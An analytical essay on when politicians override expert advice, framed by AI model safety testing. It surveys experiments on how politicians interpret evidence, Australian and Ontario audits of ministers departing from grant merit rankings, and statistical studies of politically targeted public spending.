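The argument about values is strong, and it applies to the testers as well as the minister. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain and someone must decide how much is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the testers demand stronger evidence before flagging a model, so that the revised test catches 60 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 3 per cent of safe ones. Among 1,000 models, the original test misses 20 dangerous ones and flags 90 safe ones, while the revised test misses 40 and flags 27. If officials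 act on every result, and a missed danger does 10 units of harm and a wrongful block does 1, the original test leads to less harm (290 units against 427). If both mistakes do 10 units of harm, the revised test leads to less (670 against 1,100). The official in the table who values the benefit to hospitals would release a model that the original test flagged but block one that the revised test flagged, since a flag would then mean a 69 per cent chance of danger. Part of the apparent override therefore came from the testers' earlier choice of how much evidence to require.

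Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner had anticipated this, and argued that settling on a probability means judging that the evidence is good enough. Heather Douglas later extended the argument to earlier steps in research, such as deciding whether an ambiguous patch on a rat's liver counts as a tumour. AI testers make comparable choices when a model gives a half-useful answer to a dangerous question. Elected officials therefore have a good claim to decide how much each kind of mistake matters. Their claim is weaker once they know the result and the developer's name, because a decision made for private gain can then look like a change of values.

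Voters' consent to overrides is harder to establish. They cannot approve or punish an override they never hear about, which rules out consent in most cases where advice is altered or withheld. Even an open override may please a majority by putting the risk on everyone else, and partisan patterns in public spending suggest that politicians do favour some voters over others. It's also unclear whether voters want politicians to use their freedom to override advice. Results for America's *Poll* (2026), from a group that campaigns for evidence-based policy, found that more than nine in ten likely American voters wanted data and evidence to be a top influence on policy. This is weak evidence, because respondents gave up nothing by agreeing and few people would say they prefer policy without evidence.

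Experts have biases. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Dolphin, 2026), an online forum post, summarises a study by George Borjas and Nate Breznau in which 71 research teams used the same European data to test whether immigration reduces support for welfare programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find positive effects and teams that opposed it tended to find negative ones, mostly because they chose different measures and countries.

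But an expert's error justifies an override only if the politician is likely to spot it. In the worked example, with losses of 1 and 10, releasing a flagged model would make sense only if the official had further evidence that was about nine times as likely to appear if the model were safe as if it were dangerous. A competing laboratory's results might meet that standard, but a minister's hunch would not. Expert bias is often a better reason to get a second expert opinion than to let a politician decide.

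### How politicians read evidence

Experiments on Danish councillors suggest that politicians have trouble spotting such errors when they already hold a view. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey in November 2014, and 954 replied. The survey first asked whether they preferred public or private provision of services, then showed them invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools. The first school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied, and the second had 47 and 9. The second did better, with 84 per cent satisfied against 77 per cent, although the first had more satisfied parents.

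Some councillors saw the schools labelled public and private, and others saw them labelled A and B. With the neutral labels, about three-quarters chose the right school, and their political views made no significant difference. With the real labels, 84 to 98 per cent answered correctly when the figures suited their views, but 38 to 61 per cent did when the figures most strongly contradicted their views. A parallel experiment on road maintenance showed a similar pattern, although one of its two comparisons was not statistically significant. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed a bias of about the same size.

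More evidence did not reduce the influence of councillors' prior views. In another experiment, the councillors compared two rehabilitation providers using one, three or five rows of figures, all pointing the same way. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between the councillors with the most and the least favourable views of private provision grew from 28 percentage points with one row to 50 with five. Most of the growth came from councillors who favoured private provision answering correctly more often. The gap grew by a similar amount when the public provider was better, but that increase could have been due to chance. Baekgaard and colleagues acknowledge that some councillors may have sensibly drawn on what they already knew about the two sectors, though the instructions told them to use only the figures.

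In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, to predict how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores, and then showed some of them the results of a randomised trial. On average the officials revised their estimates towards the findings, and they did so more for larger studies. About a quarter did not change their estimates, but the researchers found little sign that officials favoured results that matched their earlier beliefs.

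In a second experiment, with 1,818 mayors, the researchers invited a random group to a 45-minute talk on studies showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, attendance had raised a municipality's chance of sending the letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32 per cent. Mayors who could not stand again were as likely to adopt the policy as those who could, so electoral incentives do not seem to explain the result.

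The Danish and Brazilian results differ partly because the policies did. Danish parties are divided over public and private provision, while few politicians have strong feelings about reminder letters. But politics can matter even for an uncontroversial policy if the messenger is partisan. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024) report an experiment covering 5,678 Spanish municipalities. They sent local politicians the same research finding, that improving a town's Wikipedia page attracts tourists, through left-wing and right-wing think tanks and newspapers and through a foreign research institution with no obvious politics. When the sender shared the politicians' ideology, adoption rose by more than 65 per cent relative to a control group that received nothing. Senders with the opposing ideology had no significant effect.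 The estimated effect of the foreign institution was about half that of an aligned think tank, but too imprecise to distinguish from either that effect or zero.

Politicians opened the full material equally often whoever sent it, so the difference arose after they read it. In a follow-up survey of 1,600 policymakers, the researchers presented evidence that an apparently helpful policy did harm. Respondents changed their minds much less when the evidence came from an ideological opponent. A neutral source persuaded them as well as a friendly one.

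None of these experiments dealt with AI or involved national ministers. The Danish councillors knew that the figures were invented and lost nothing by misreading them. The Brazilian and Spanish politicians were considering cheap policies that no powerful industry opposed, whereas a minister deciding on a frontier model may face a company with billions of dollars at stake. The experiments measured how politicians read findings or whether they adopted a policy, so they cannot show how often a minister would reject an expert recommendation.

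These studies suggest how a technically sound warning could fail. A longer report may not persuade a minister who has already taken a public position on regulation, and a governing party may discount accurate findings if it regards the testers as allies of its opponents. Holding politicians to account for how they read evidence might help, as it does with students and ordinary citizens, but García-Hombrados and colleagues note that policymakers in experiments by Christensen and Moynihan resisted attempts to correct their bias. The neutral labels in the Danish study worked better. A ministry could copy them by asking officials to judge a test result before telling them which company built the model, although officials might guess the company because there are so few frontier developers.

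## Audits that compare merit rankings with ministers' choices

The experiments tested how politicians read invented or low-stakes evidence. Public auditors in Australia and Ontario, Canada, have examined what ministers did with real advice. They compared officials' rankings of grant applications with the projects ministers funded and worked out how often the two differed.

### How auditors rebuild a decision

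Auditors rebuild the merit list from the officials' scores and find its cut-off, then compare the list with the minister's approvals. In the Australian sports scheme, clubs and councils asked for nearly A$397 million and the government eventually provided A$100 million. Funding projects in order of merit would have used up that money at a score of 74, so the auditors used 74 as the cut-off. Of the 684 projects the minister funded, 417 (61 per cent) had scored below 74.

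This comparison measures the departure from merit but does not identify who caused it. To find that out, the auditors put the drafts of the recommendations in date order, together with the emails between officials and ministerial staff, and look for when each project joined or left the list. If a project first appears in a list from the minister's office and a few days later in the officials' recommendations, the officials have probably altered their advice.

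The auditors also calculate how much each electoral district would have received if the money had followed the scores, and subtract this from what it did receive. Raw totals would be misleading, because a fund for country towns will pay out heavily in districts held by a rural party even if civil servants make every decision.

### Three rounds of sports grants

Under the sports scheme's guidelines, an assessment panel and then Sport Australia's board would recommend projects, and the sport minister, Bridget McKenzie, would make the final choice. The Australian National Audit Office could not find any legal authority for the minister's role. Parliament had given Sport Australia the power to make grants. A minister could direct the agency in writing, and Parliament would see the direction, but McKenzie never issued one. Health department officials had noted that they might need legal advice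 about the minister's authority but did not ask for any.

In the first round, the board had endorsed 426 projects by 17 November 2018. But the minister's office had obtained the draft scores on 8 November, the day before the assessment panel met, and its staff were already drawing up their own list. On 20 November they recorded their method. They had picked out 705 applications from electorates that the governing Coalition of the Liberal and National parties either held by a small margin or was targeting at the 2019 election. They had dropped applications that scored below 60, along with some other outliers, and had consulted members of parliament. Their first proposal would have funded 17 per cent of the applications from these electorates and 7 per cent of the rest.

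The agency had prepared a brief recommending the board's 426 projects, but held it back when the minister's office said the budget might grow. On 5 December the office sent the agency its own list. Two days later the agency recommended 221 projects to the minister. Of these, 130 had the support of both the board and the minister's office, 89 came only from the office's list, and two came only from the board's. Officials did not tell the minister that the board had endorsed a different list.

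On 9 December, officials warned that 16 projects on the office's list had scored too low or asked for things the scheme did not fund, and the office kept only one of them. After further changes, the minister funded 224 projects. This sequence is why a count based on the formal brief includes only nine overrides, although the board had not endorsed 91 of the projects.

In the second round the panel and the board had no part in choosing projects. On 25 January 2019 the agency lodged a brief recommending 204 projects selected by score, but recalled it within 20 minutes because the minister's office had warned of a late change. The minister's office then sent its own choices. The agency revised its list to 212 projects, the office told it what to add and remove, and the final brief asked the minister to approve 232. This time the officials disclosed the changes, writing that the list reflected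 "the amendments requested by you" and contained projects that carried risk.

Of the 232 approvals, 162 (70 per cent) were missing from the agency's original list and 124 (53 per cent) from its revised list, but the final brief recommended all 232. A researcher who had only one of these documents would report an override rate of 70, 53 or 0 per cent for the same round, depending on which one it was.

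In the third round, the minister openly overrode the agency's advice. The minister's office had already sent the agency its choices, but on 3 April the agency recommended 245 projects of its own, with scores between 62 and 98. The signed brief came back on 11 April, about five weeks before the federal election, with a different list of 228 projects that had scored between 39 and 95. The agency had not recommended 167 of them (73 per cent). It had asked the minister to record reasons for any changes and to note the risks of approving so many grants so late. McKenzie responded to the risks by writing that the agency should "execute as many agreements as possible by 30 June 2019".

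Nine of the projects on the minister's third list were submitted or amended months after applications closed. The minister's office had invited five new applications and let four earlier applicants amend theirs, relying on a clause in the guidelines about "emerging issues". The agency objected that it had already told many clubs and members of parliament that they were too late. The agency had recommended one of the nine, which scored 92 in its original form. The other eight scored between 40 and 71, and all nine received grants.

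| Round | Projects approved | Missing from the agency's own list | Missing from the first list that reached the minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 91 (41%) | 9 (4%) |
| 2 | 232 | 162 (70%) | 124 (53%) |
| 3 | 228 | 167 (73%) | 167 (73%) |
| All | 684 | 420 (61%) | 300 (44%) |

The total of 420 is close to the 417 approvals that scored below 74, but the two counts use different lists. Officials wanted to fund more than 400 projects in the first round, so they ranked small, medium and large projects separately instead of choosing the highest scores overall. They recommended almost every small project that scored above 61.5, while large ones needed more than 87.5. The published guidelines did not provide for separate rankings, so a few of the departures from merit began with the officials.

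### Which seats gained

The party totals did not show favouritism towards the government. The minister's chief of staff told the auditors that the office had been sensitive to accusations of pork-barrelling, the use of public money to win votes in particular places, and had checked how the grants were spread. The auditors repeated the office's analysis for all three rounds. Electorates held by the governing Coalition had 60 per cent of the approved projects, compared with 66 per cent of those the agency's assessors had recommended. Electorates held by the opposition Labor Party had 35 per cent of the approved projects and 26 per cent of the recommended ones.

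The auditors found that the gap between actual and merit-based funding varied with how closely the parties were contesting a seat. Marginal Coalition seats received A$28.0 million, 9 per cent more than the A$25.8 million they would have received on merit. The 17 seats that the Coalition hoped to take received 79 grants worth A$13.0 million, compared with 54 grants worth A$9.2 million on merit. Safe and fairly safe Coalition seats received 14 per cent less than they would have on merit.

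The electoral strategy does not explain every choice. The Coalition was targeting Braddon, in Tasmania, but the highest-scoring application there, with 93, never received a grant, while the fourth- and fifth-ranked ones received grants in the first round. Seven applicants across the country scored 90 or more and received nothing, and five of them were in marginal or targeted seats. The office left no record of its reasons.

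Ministerial staff also preferred small grants. Awarded on merit, A$100 million would have paid for 453 projects, but the minister funded 684, which gave politicians more projects to announce. In the first two rounds, the minister's office told Coalition members of parliament about the successful projects in their districts a week or two before it told other members.

### Pools and "other factors" in a regional fund

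In 2022 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) reported on a much larger scheme, the Building Better Regions Fund, which had awarded A$1.15 billion to 1,293 projects in five rounds. One department scored applications for economic benefits, social benefits, the applicant's ability to deliver, and the difference a grant would make. A second department turned the scores into recommendations, and a panel of ministers chose the projects. The government did not publish the panel's membership.

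Infrastructure projects received 98 per cent of the money, and 65 per cent of those the panel approved were not among the most meritorious. In the first round, 75 per cent of the approved infrastructure projects had scored highly, but in later rounds only 13 to 55 per cent had. Electorates held by the Nationals, the Coalition's rural partner, received A$104 million (29 per cent) more than they would have on merit. According to SBS News' *Funds from Coalition's $1.15 billion regional grants scheme given to projects without*, the Nationals held only 24 per cent of the electorates concerned. Electorates held by every other party, including the Nationals' Liberal partners, received less than they would have on merit.

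The fund's guidelines allowed the panel to depart from the scores. After the four criteria, they listed "other factors" that ministers could consider, including the spread of projects across regions, the risk to the government's reputation and the government's priorities. The list was not exhaustive. Applicants had no chance to address these factors in their forms, and officials did not assess every application against them. While the guidelines were in draft, the finance department, which administers the federal grant rules, asked whether the factors amounted to a second assessment, but the draft did not change. The department running the fund later told the auditors that the list only explained the ministers' discretion to approve or reject a grant for any proper reason.

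In the first two rounds, ministers who rejected the department's advice usually wrote that officials had scored an application too high or too low, but did not change the score. The auditors checked the second round's explanations against the emails and concluded that the ministers had mainly wanted to manage how projects were distributed among electorates, and had considered whether they could defend their choices under scrutiny.

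From the third round, the panel cited the other factors, often using one statement for a group of projects. In the fourth round, ministers funded two projects in the electorate of Calare that had scored 24, and refused others that had scored 25, 26 and 30. The recorded reasons were that a project was in a drought-affected area or would have a regional impact. But the round was open only to projects in drought-affected areas, so drought could not explain why ministers chose one over another.

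Federal rules require ministers to report to the finance minister each year any grant they approved after officials recommended rejecting it. The department weakened this requirement by recommending more projects than the fund could pay for. In the third round it recommended a pool of 142 infrastructure projects worth A$419 million, about twice the money available. Ministers still chose 112 of the 166 projects they approved (67 per cent) from outside the pool. The Parliament of Australia's *Adherence to the Commonwealth grants rules and guidelines* gives 87 per cent for the same round, probably because that figure compares the approved projects with only the top-scoring ones that the budget would have covered.

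In the fifth round the department recommended that the panel choose from all 528 projects that met a minimum standard. Together they were worth A$761 million, against a budget of A$200 million that was later raised to A$300 million. Ministers could now approve the lowest-scoring project in the pool ahead of the highest without having to report it. The auditors found that 173 of the projects approved in that round had not scored highly.

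The department told the auditors that its approach let ministers decide matters they were better placed to judge. It later said that "pool" had been the wrong word, because officials had scored and ranked every application in the material they gave ministers. The ranking was indeed available to the panel, but a ranking without a recommendation does not trigger the duty to report. An AI safety institute would have the same effect if it told a minister that every model above a low minimum standard was suitable for release.

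The panel also failed to record its reasons for 179 decisions, 164 to refuse projects that the department had recommended and 15 to approve projects that the department had not recommended. Departmental officials kept notes at the first round's meetings but not at later ones. In the third round the panel cancelled its meeting, and the chair approved the final list without holding another. Officials had delivered information about individual projects to the chair's office on a USB drive twelve days before the department gave its formal advice for that round, and they kept no full record of the drive's contents.

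Fiona Nash, a former Nationals minister who sat on the panel for the first round, supported the auditors' recommendations but defended the panel's purpose. She called the department's scoring sound, but said the officials worked in cities and did not know the regional communities where the projects would be built, knowledge that ministers were supposed to supply. The first round gives this argument some support, since its results followed the scores more closely than those of any later round. The argument is harder to apply to later rounds, when the ministers' stated reasons contained little local knowledge.

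### Ontario's training fund

In Ontario the officials did not alter their rankings, so the override rate is easier to calculate. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Skills Development Fund Training Stream* (2025) examines five rounds of job-training grants worth more than C$1.3 billion. Civil servants scored each application out of 100 and ranked it high (73 or more), medium (63 to 72), low (34 to 62) or poor. They sent the rankings to the labour minister's office, which chose the winners and set the size of each grant. Provincial spending rules allowed this, and the published guidelines gave the ministry the final choice.

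The minister's office approved 1,014 of 3,343 applications. Of these, 549 (54 per cent) had ranked medium, low or poor, and they received C$742 million, or 56 per cent of the money. The office rejected 670 high-ranked applications. It funded higher-ranked applications more often, approving 41 per cent of those ranked high, 32 per cent of those ranked medium and 26 per cent of those ranked low. But rank mattered less over time, and applications ranked below high rose from 44 per cent of approvals in the second round to 68 per cent in the fifth.

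The Ontario figure of 54 per cent is not directly comparable with the 61 per cent in the Australian sports scheme, because the Australian auditors worked out which projects the budget would have covered, while the Ontario auditors counted every approved application that officials had ranked below the top band. In Ontario, high-ranked applications outnumbered all approvals, so the office had plenty of strong candidates to choose from.

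Opposition politicians have concentrated on lobbying. The auditors identified 64 successful applicants with low or medium ranks that had hired registered lobbyists before the minister's office selected their applications. They received about C$126 million. Another 39 applicants with lobbyists had high ranks and received about C$58 million. Lobbyists represented about 12 per cent of the lower-ranked successful applicants and 8 per cent of the high-ranked ones. These figures are suggestive, but nobody can say how much a lobbyist improved an application's chances without knowing how many refused applicants had also hired one. The auditors said only that the arrangement could create an appearance of preferential treatment.

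In the first two rounds, the minister's office gave civil servants no written reason for any of its 388 approvals, 193 of which had ranked medium or low. From the third round on, it gave reasons for 569 of 626 approvals (91 per cent). Some reasons were wrong. In the fifth round, the office justified five choices by saying officials had ranked them high, when officials had ranked them low or medium.

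Other reasons the minister's office gave did not address the officials' objections. An official scored one organisation's proposal to train young people in management and marketing at 47 per cent, noting that the organisation had no governing board, had never managed public money and had inflated its budget. The minister's office awarded it C$4 million, a larger grant than 95 per cent of that round's winners received, and wrote that the office could deal with the risks when negotiating the contract. The organisation later missed targets and filed incomplete reports.

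Some press coverage wrongly reported that the office of the labour minister, David Piccini, had funded low-scoring applicants without documenting why. *Correction from The Canadian Press* (Jones, 2025) withdrew that claim. The auditor had said this about funding rounds before Piccini took over. Piccini's office had mostly recorded its reasons, though not always adequately.

The government defended both the choices and the minister's right to make them. Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, said the civil servants did a great job but were not out in the field talking to front-line workers. Global News' *Ontario labour minister unrepentant amid skills development fund scandal* reported that Piccini refused to apologise for investing in workers and did not plan to give up the power to intervene, although the ministry had agreed to the auditor's recommendation to normally choose the highest-scoring applications.

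In October 2025, Piccini also gave the legislature an example of a deliberate override. He said that adults with disabilities often could not meet some of the scheme's requirements, so his office had chosen a lower-scoring project run by a charity called Melly's Workplace (Woodward, 2026, *Ontario labour minister defends transparency stumbles during Skills Development Fund announcement*). An elected official is entitled to give this kind of reason, because it concerns whom the money should help.

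Outsiders have not been able to check it. CTV News requested the charity's applications under freedom of information law, and the province's information commissioner issued an order covering this request and eight others. In December 2026 the ministry was still months late in responding to that order. By then, the integrity commissioner had separately been investigating for almost a year whether Piccini broke any laws while running the fund. The ministry, under a new minister, says it now selects projects more openly. Jones (2026), in *Ontario announces $10M in new skills development funding*, reports that applicants must now disclose any registered lobbyists.

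### When ministers followed the ranking

Ministers often departed from the scores when awarding infrastructure grants from Australia's regional fund, but they mostly accepted them in its smaller community stream, which paid for local events, plans and training. Community grants averaged about A$46,000, compared with A$1.57 million for infrastructure. In the third, fourth and fifth rounds, the panel approved exactly as many community projects as the department had recommended (164, 54 and 101). The ministers and the "other factors" they could consider were the same in both streams, so the rules alone cannot explain why they overrode one set of rankings and accepted the other.

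Grant size is one likely explanation, since a new sports centre matters more to a local member than a weekend festival. Scarcity is another, since in the fifth round all 101 community projects that met the minimum standard received a grant and ministers did not have to choose between them. Ministers also sometimes agreed with advice they had not considered. In the third round, the panel members' offices agreed to approve the department's community recommendations before the department had delivered them.

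The Growing Regions Program, a later federal fund for regional projects, is a better test because many more applicants wanted money than the government could fund. According to a later ANAO audit, a panel reviewed 650 expressions of interest in the first round and found 443 suitable to go forward. Officials then assessed 311 full applications worth A$1.5 billion and recommended 54, for up to A$300 million. This time the department named specific projects that the budget could cover.

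According to Government Career's *Regional fund gaps spotted*, the minister approved 40 of the 54 projects the department recommended and refused the other 14, suggesting that they belonged under health, housing or disability programmes. The minister therefore overrode 26 per cent of these recommendations, but did not approve any projects that officials had turned down. The Minister for Infrastructure's *ANAO finds Growing Regions Program follows rules* presents the audit as a vindication and quotes its finding that recommendations and decisions largely complied with the federal grant rules, which the government tightened further in 2024.

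Government Career reports that three highly ranked projects were removed from the merit list and seven lower-ranked ones were added before the list reached the minister.

### What the audits leave open

These audits cannot show how often ministers override advice across all schemes, because auditors do not pick schemes at random. The sports audit followed a request from the opposition's legal affairs spokesman, after a Liberal candidate who was not yet a member of parliament presented a bowling club with a cheque for a A$127,373 grant from the scheme. The regional fund was its department's largest open, competitive programme, and a parliamentary committee had named it as a priority for audit. Each of the two audits cost about A$615,000, so the audit office can carry out only a few. Schemes that attract complaints and parliamentary attention probably have more overrides than others.

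Many grants also lack a ranking that auditors could use. Between the end of 2017 and the middle of 2021, only 20 per cent of the grants that Australian federal bodies reported under the grant rules came from an open competition. For the other 80 per cent, ministers may have followed advice more closely, or they may have received less of it.

A second limitation is that the auditors treat the officials' scores as the measure of merit, and the scores can be wrong. Sport Australia had planned for three people to assess the merit of each application, but for 47 per cent only one person did. Where two assessors disagreed widely, the agency averaged their scores instead of resolving the difference. It accepted four applications for electronic scoreboards but rejected ten others as ineligible because they asked for scoreboards. One senior employee had an undeclared connection to an organisation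 linked to some applicants. The regional fund's auditors did not examine the quality of the scoring, and in one round as many as 61 projects shared the same score.

The scoring is so rough that a project scoring 73 may be as good as one scoring 75, although the auditors count funding the first as a departure from merit and funding the second as a proper award. Wider gaps are more convincing evidence of a departure from merit. Sport Australia gave a score of 98 to a plan, costing less than A$45,000, for accessible toilets at a skating venue. The minister never funded it but funded a project that scored 39.

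Ontario's auditors also tested whether the scores predicted results. They checked 125 applications and judged that officials had scored them reasonably and accurately. They also compared the results of 540 completed projects with the targets in their contracts. High-ranked projects reached 98 per cent of their target for participants, 90 per cent for people finishing the course and 68 per cent for people finding work within 60 days. Low-ranked projects reached 70, 71 and 51 per cent respectively.

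The low-ranked projects that the minister's office chose did worse than the high-ranked ones. This weakens the argument that ministers know things that officials don't, because if the office had been picking out good projects that the scoring had missed, its low-ranked choices should have done about as well.

The evidence is inconclusive. The ministry's analysis of the first two rounds found no significant relationship between rank and results. Applicants also negotiated their own targets, so a cautious applicant could succeed by promising little. One low-ranked success was a grant to train only the applicant, and it met all 12 of its targets. In a smaller sample, projects that scored well for innovation reached only 34 per cent of their employment target, while those that scored badly reached 74 per cent. That would be a reason to change the criteria, as the auditors recommended, and the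 ministry could do so for all applicants instead of making individual exceptions.

Location raises a different problem, because spreading money across a country is a legitimate aim that a project's score may not reflect. A government could reasonably fund the second-best proposal for a hall, in a town that has none, ahead of the best proposal, in a city that has several. The regional fund's guidelines listed geographical spread as a factor, so applicants knew it might count, but the sports scheme's applicants did not know that being in a marginal seat would help. In England's Towns Fund, ministers also chose among places that officials had ranked.

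A government can pursue aims like these without overrides by writing them into the criteria. Some rounds of the Ontario fund already had a separate priority pool for projects that supported people with disabilities, and from the second round these projects had a lower target for completion. If the scores still put projects like Melly's Workplace at a disadvantage, the minister could have changed the scoring before the next round opened, which would also have helped similar charities.

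The audits vary in how strong their evidence about motive is. For the sports grants, the minister's staff wrote down that they were giving priority to marginal and targeted seats. For the regional fund, emails show that ministers' offices sorted applications by electorate and collected the preferences of local members, but the records of the panel's own discussions are thin. The Ontario auditors did not compare electoral districts, so their figures show that the minister's office often passed over the officials' first choices, but not whether the government's own districts did better as a result.

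## Statistical studies of who receives discretionary public money

Distributive politics is the study of how political motives shape who receives public money. Researchers in this field can work from payment records alone, without the merit list that auditors need. They examine whether a place receives more once it becomes useful to the politicians in charge, and the records let them do this for thousands of places over decades.

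### Comparing a district with itself

When researchers have no official scores showing which districts had the better claim, they can compare each district with its own past. Suppose two American congressional districts both have opposition representatives. District A receives $400 million a year and district B $600 million. The president's party then wins A. The next year A receives $441 million, a rise of 10.25 per cent, and B receives $630 million, a rise of 5 per cent. If A's funding would otherwise have grown at the same rate as B's, the change of party raised it by about 5 per cent (1.1025/1.05 = 1.05). Economists call this a difference-in-differences design.

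Berry, Burden and Howell (2009), in *The President and the Distribution of Federal Spending*, used a regression, an equation that makes this comparison for every district at once:

ln(outlays_it) = β0 + α_i + δ_t + β1 P_it + ψ X_it + ε_it

The subscript i is a district and t is a year. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the federal money the district received, so the effects on the right can be read roughly as percentages. α_i is a constant for each district and accounts for whatever stays the same there, such as a large university or a long coastline. δ_t is a constant for each year and accounts for whatever affects every district, such as a recession. P_it equals 1 in years when the district's representative belongs to the president's party and 0 in other years. X_it is other facts about the representative, such as whether they chair a committee, and ψ is the effects of those facts.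 β0 is the starting level, and ε_it is what the equation leaves unexplained. The researchers want to know β1. If it is 0.05, a district receives about 5 per cent more when its representative and the president share a party.

Berry and colleagues used data on nearly all federal domestic spending from 1984 to 2004, about $20.8 trillion. Programmes such as Social Security pay by formula and leave little room for favours, so the analysis concentrated on the 24 per cent of spending that went through programmes whose spending varied widely between districts. It had 7,882 observations, each for one district in one year.

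Districts moved in or out of alignment with the president 979 times. In 219 cases the district had elected a new representative, and in the other 760 a new president had taken office. The White House changed party only twice in those years, in 1993 and 2001, so most of the evidence comes from those two changes. A new president also brings new policies. A Democrat might spend more on city buses because they believe in public transport, and the extra money for Democratic cities would raise β1 even though it was not favouritism.

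A district can also change party for a reason that affects its funding. If a steelworks closes, the town may vote out its council and qualify for more aid in the same year. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing towns where the governing party narrowly won with towns where it narrowly lost. These towns should be similar, because little more than luck separates them, so if their grants then diverge, the election result is probably the cause. In a 2012 study of Brazil, Fernanda Brollo and Tommaso Nannicini used this method and found that municipalities whose mayors belonged to the president's coalition received about a third more discretionary infrastructure money in the years before elections. Most of the gap arose because the federal government withheld money from opposition mayors who had won narrowly. The method cannot measure the effect in places where elections are not close.

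### Marginal seats, loyal supporters and allies

Researchers have made three main predictions about where politicians will send money. The first is that they will send it to marginal seats, where a small shift in votes would change the winner. Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull argued in 1987 that governments would target voters with no strong attachment to a party, because a benefit is more likely to change how they vote.

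Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins predicted in 1986 that politicians who dislike risk would reward loyal supporters, because they can foresee how those supporters will respond. On this view, a safe seat could receive more public money than a marginal one.

The third prediction is that funding depends on which party holds local office. *Intergovernmental Grants as Signals and the Alignment Effect*, by Bracco, Lockwood and colleagues, models voters who judge a mayor by local services but cannot see the national grant that helped pay for them. The national government can therefore make allied mayors look competent by sending them more money.

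Political institutions should affect which prediction holds. In systems with strong parties, which include most parliamentary ones, leaders can direct money to the colleagues most at risk of losing their seats, while legislators with more individual power look after their own supporters. Researchers also expect more favouritism in countries with one representative per district, because voters there know which politician to credit for a new road.

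The predictions can be hard to separate in practice. Money going to a marginal seat held by the governing party fits the first and third predictions, and money going to a safe seat held by that party fits the second and third.

### Results from the United States

Berry and colleagues found clear support for the ally prediction. In their fuller models, districts whose representative belonged to the president's party received about 5 per cent more from the programmes studied, which is $27 million a year for the average district, or roughly $50 per resident. The result held when they left out each president in turn. The effect is modest, because these programmes made up only about a quarter of federal domestic spending, and $27 million is little more than 1 per cent of the total an average district received.

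Representatives who had won by less than five percentage points obtained about 8 per cent more for their districts, while those in their first term obtained about 3 per cent less. Committee chairs and members of the majority party in Congress, whom earlier research had credited with great influence over spending, had no statistically significant advantage. Nor did moderate members of the opposition, whose votes a president might want to win with spending. The published version, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), covered 24 years of spending and again found that districts received more when their representative belonged to the president's party.

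Kriner and Reeves (2015), in *Presidential Particularism and Divide-the-Dollar Politics*, studied all federal grants to American counties from 1984 to 2008. Counties whose representatives belonged to the president's party received more money, but the advantage was much larger for counties in swing states and in states that had strongly backed the president. The swing-state advantage grew in years when a president was seeking re-election. Within swing states, the counties that voted most heavily for the president's party gained most. These results support both the prediction that money goes to marginal seats and the prediction that it goes to loyal supporters.

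The two studies' findings on swing states differ. Berry and colleagues also estimated that these states received more, but their estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. The studies compare different places, cover different years and include different programmes, any of which could explain the different findings.

Researchers often find that loyal states receive extra money, but Fu (2023) argues that this could reflect a president's policy priorities instead of an attempt to win elections. A president elected on a promise to help farmers will send money to farming states, which probably voted for that president. Payment data alone cannot distinguish keeping a promise from rewarding supporters. Extra money for swing states is easier to interpret, because few policy aims would favour a state for being evenly divided.

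### Results from other countries

*Bringing Home the Bacon* (Leigh 2008) examined four Australian programmes during the 2001 to 2004 election cycle, under the Liberal-National Coalition government. The programmes ranged from A$1.1 billion for local roads to A$2.5 million in small equipment grants for volunteer groups, some of them under A$100. After controlling for population characteristics, Leigh found that electorates held by the Coalition received more money and more grants. Marginal Coalition seats did no better than safe ones, although a country with strong parties, like Australia, would be expected to favour marginal seats. Earlier studies of a 1990s Australian sports grants scheme had found that money went mainly to swing voters, and auditors later found the same in the 2018 sports scheme.

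The studies from elsewhere that Leigh reviewed also disagree about whether governments favour loyal supporters or swing voters. Canadian regional development grants, Italian provincial infrastructure and New Deal spending in the United States appeared to favour loyal supporters, while Canadian job-training grants, French road spending and allocations to Indian states appeared to favour swing voters. Canada appears in both groups, so differences between countries' institutions can't fully explain the disagreement.

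Matz Dahlberg and Eva Johansson (2002) studied a temporary Swedish environmental programme in which the national government alone chose the municipalities that would receive grants, which made it an unusually direct test of political influence on grants. The money went disproportionately to regions with many swing voters, and they found no support for the prediction that the government would reward its own supporters. This is good evidence about one programme, but a government might behave differently with a permanent scheme.

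Evidence from England supports the prediction that governments favour their political allies. Fouirnaies and Mutlu-Eren (2015), in *English Bacon*, studied grants to local councils from 1992 to 2012 and estimated that governments gave up to 17 per cent more to councils their own party controlled. The effect was strongest near local elections, in swing councils, and where a council's institutions made it easier for a party to claim credit.

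A later study, *Ill-gotten gains* (Clegg and Davies, 2024), found a smaller advantage for English councils politically aligned with the government. It extended a 2001 study that had found favouritism towards Conservative councils under Conservative governments in the 1980s and 1990s. The new study covered specific grants from 2008 to 2019, under Labour, coalition and Conservative governments. *Westminster funds favour politically aligned local authorities*, Clegg and Davies's summary on an LSE blog, puts the average advantage at £3.94 million a year, or about 2.5 per cent. The 17 per cent figure is higher partly because it is a maximum, but the two studies also cover different years and grants.

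Ifan (2025), in *Bangers and cash*, repeated the analysis across Great Britain. English councils received more money after they came under the control of the same party as the UK government. The bias was weaker in Wales, and Scotland showed none. Ifan suggests that Scotland may differ because it relies less on specific grants, which are easier to target, or because of its electoral system or the rules governing relations between its national and local governments. If the first explanation is right, a government can reduce favouritism by making fewer individual awards.

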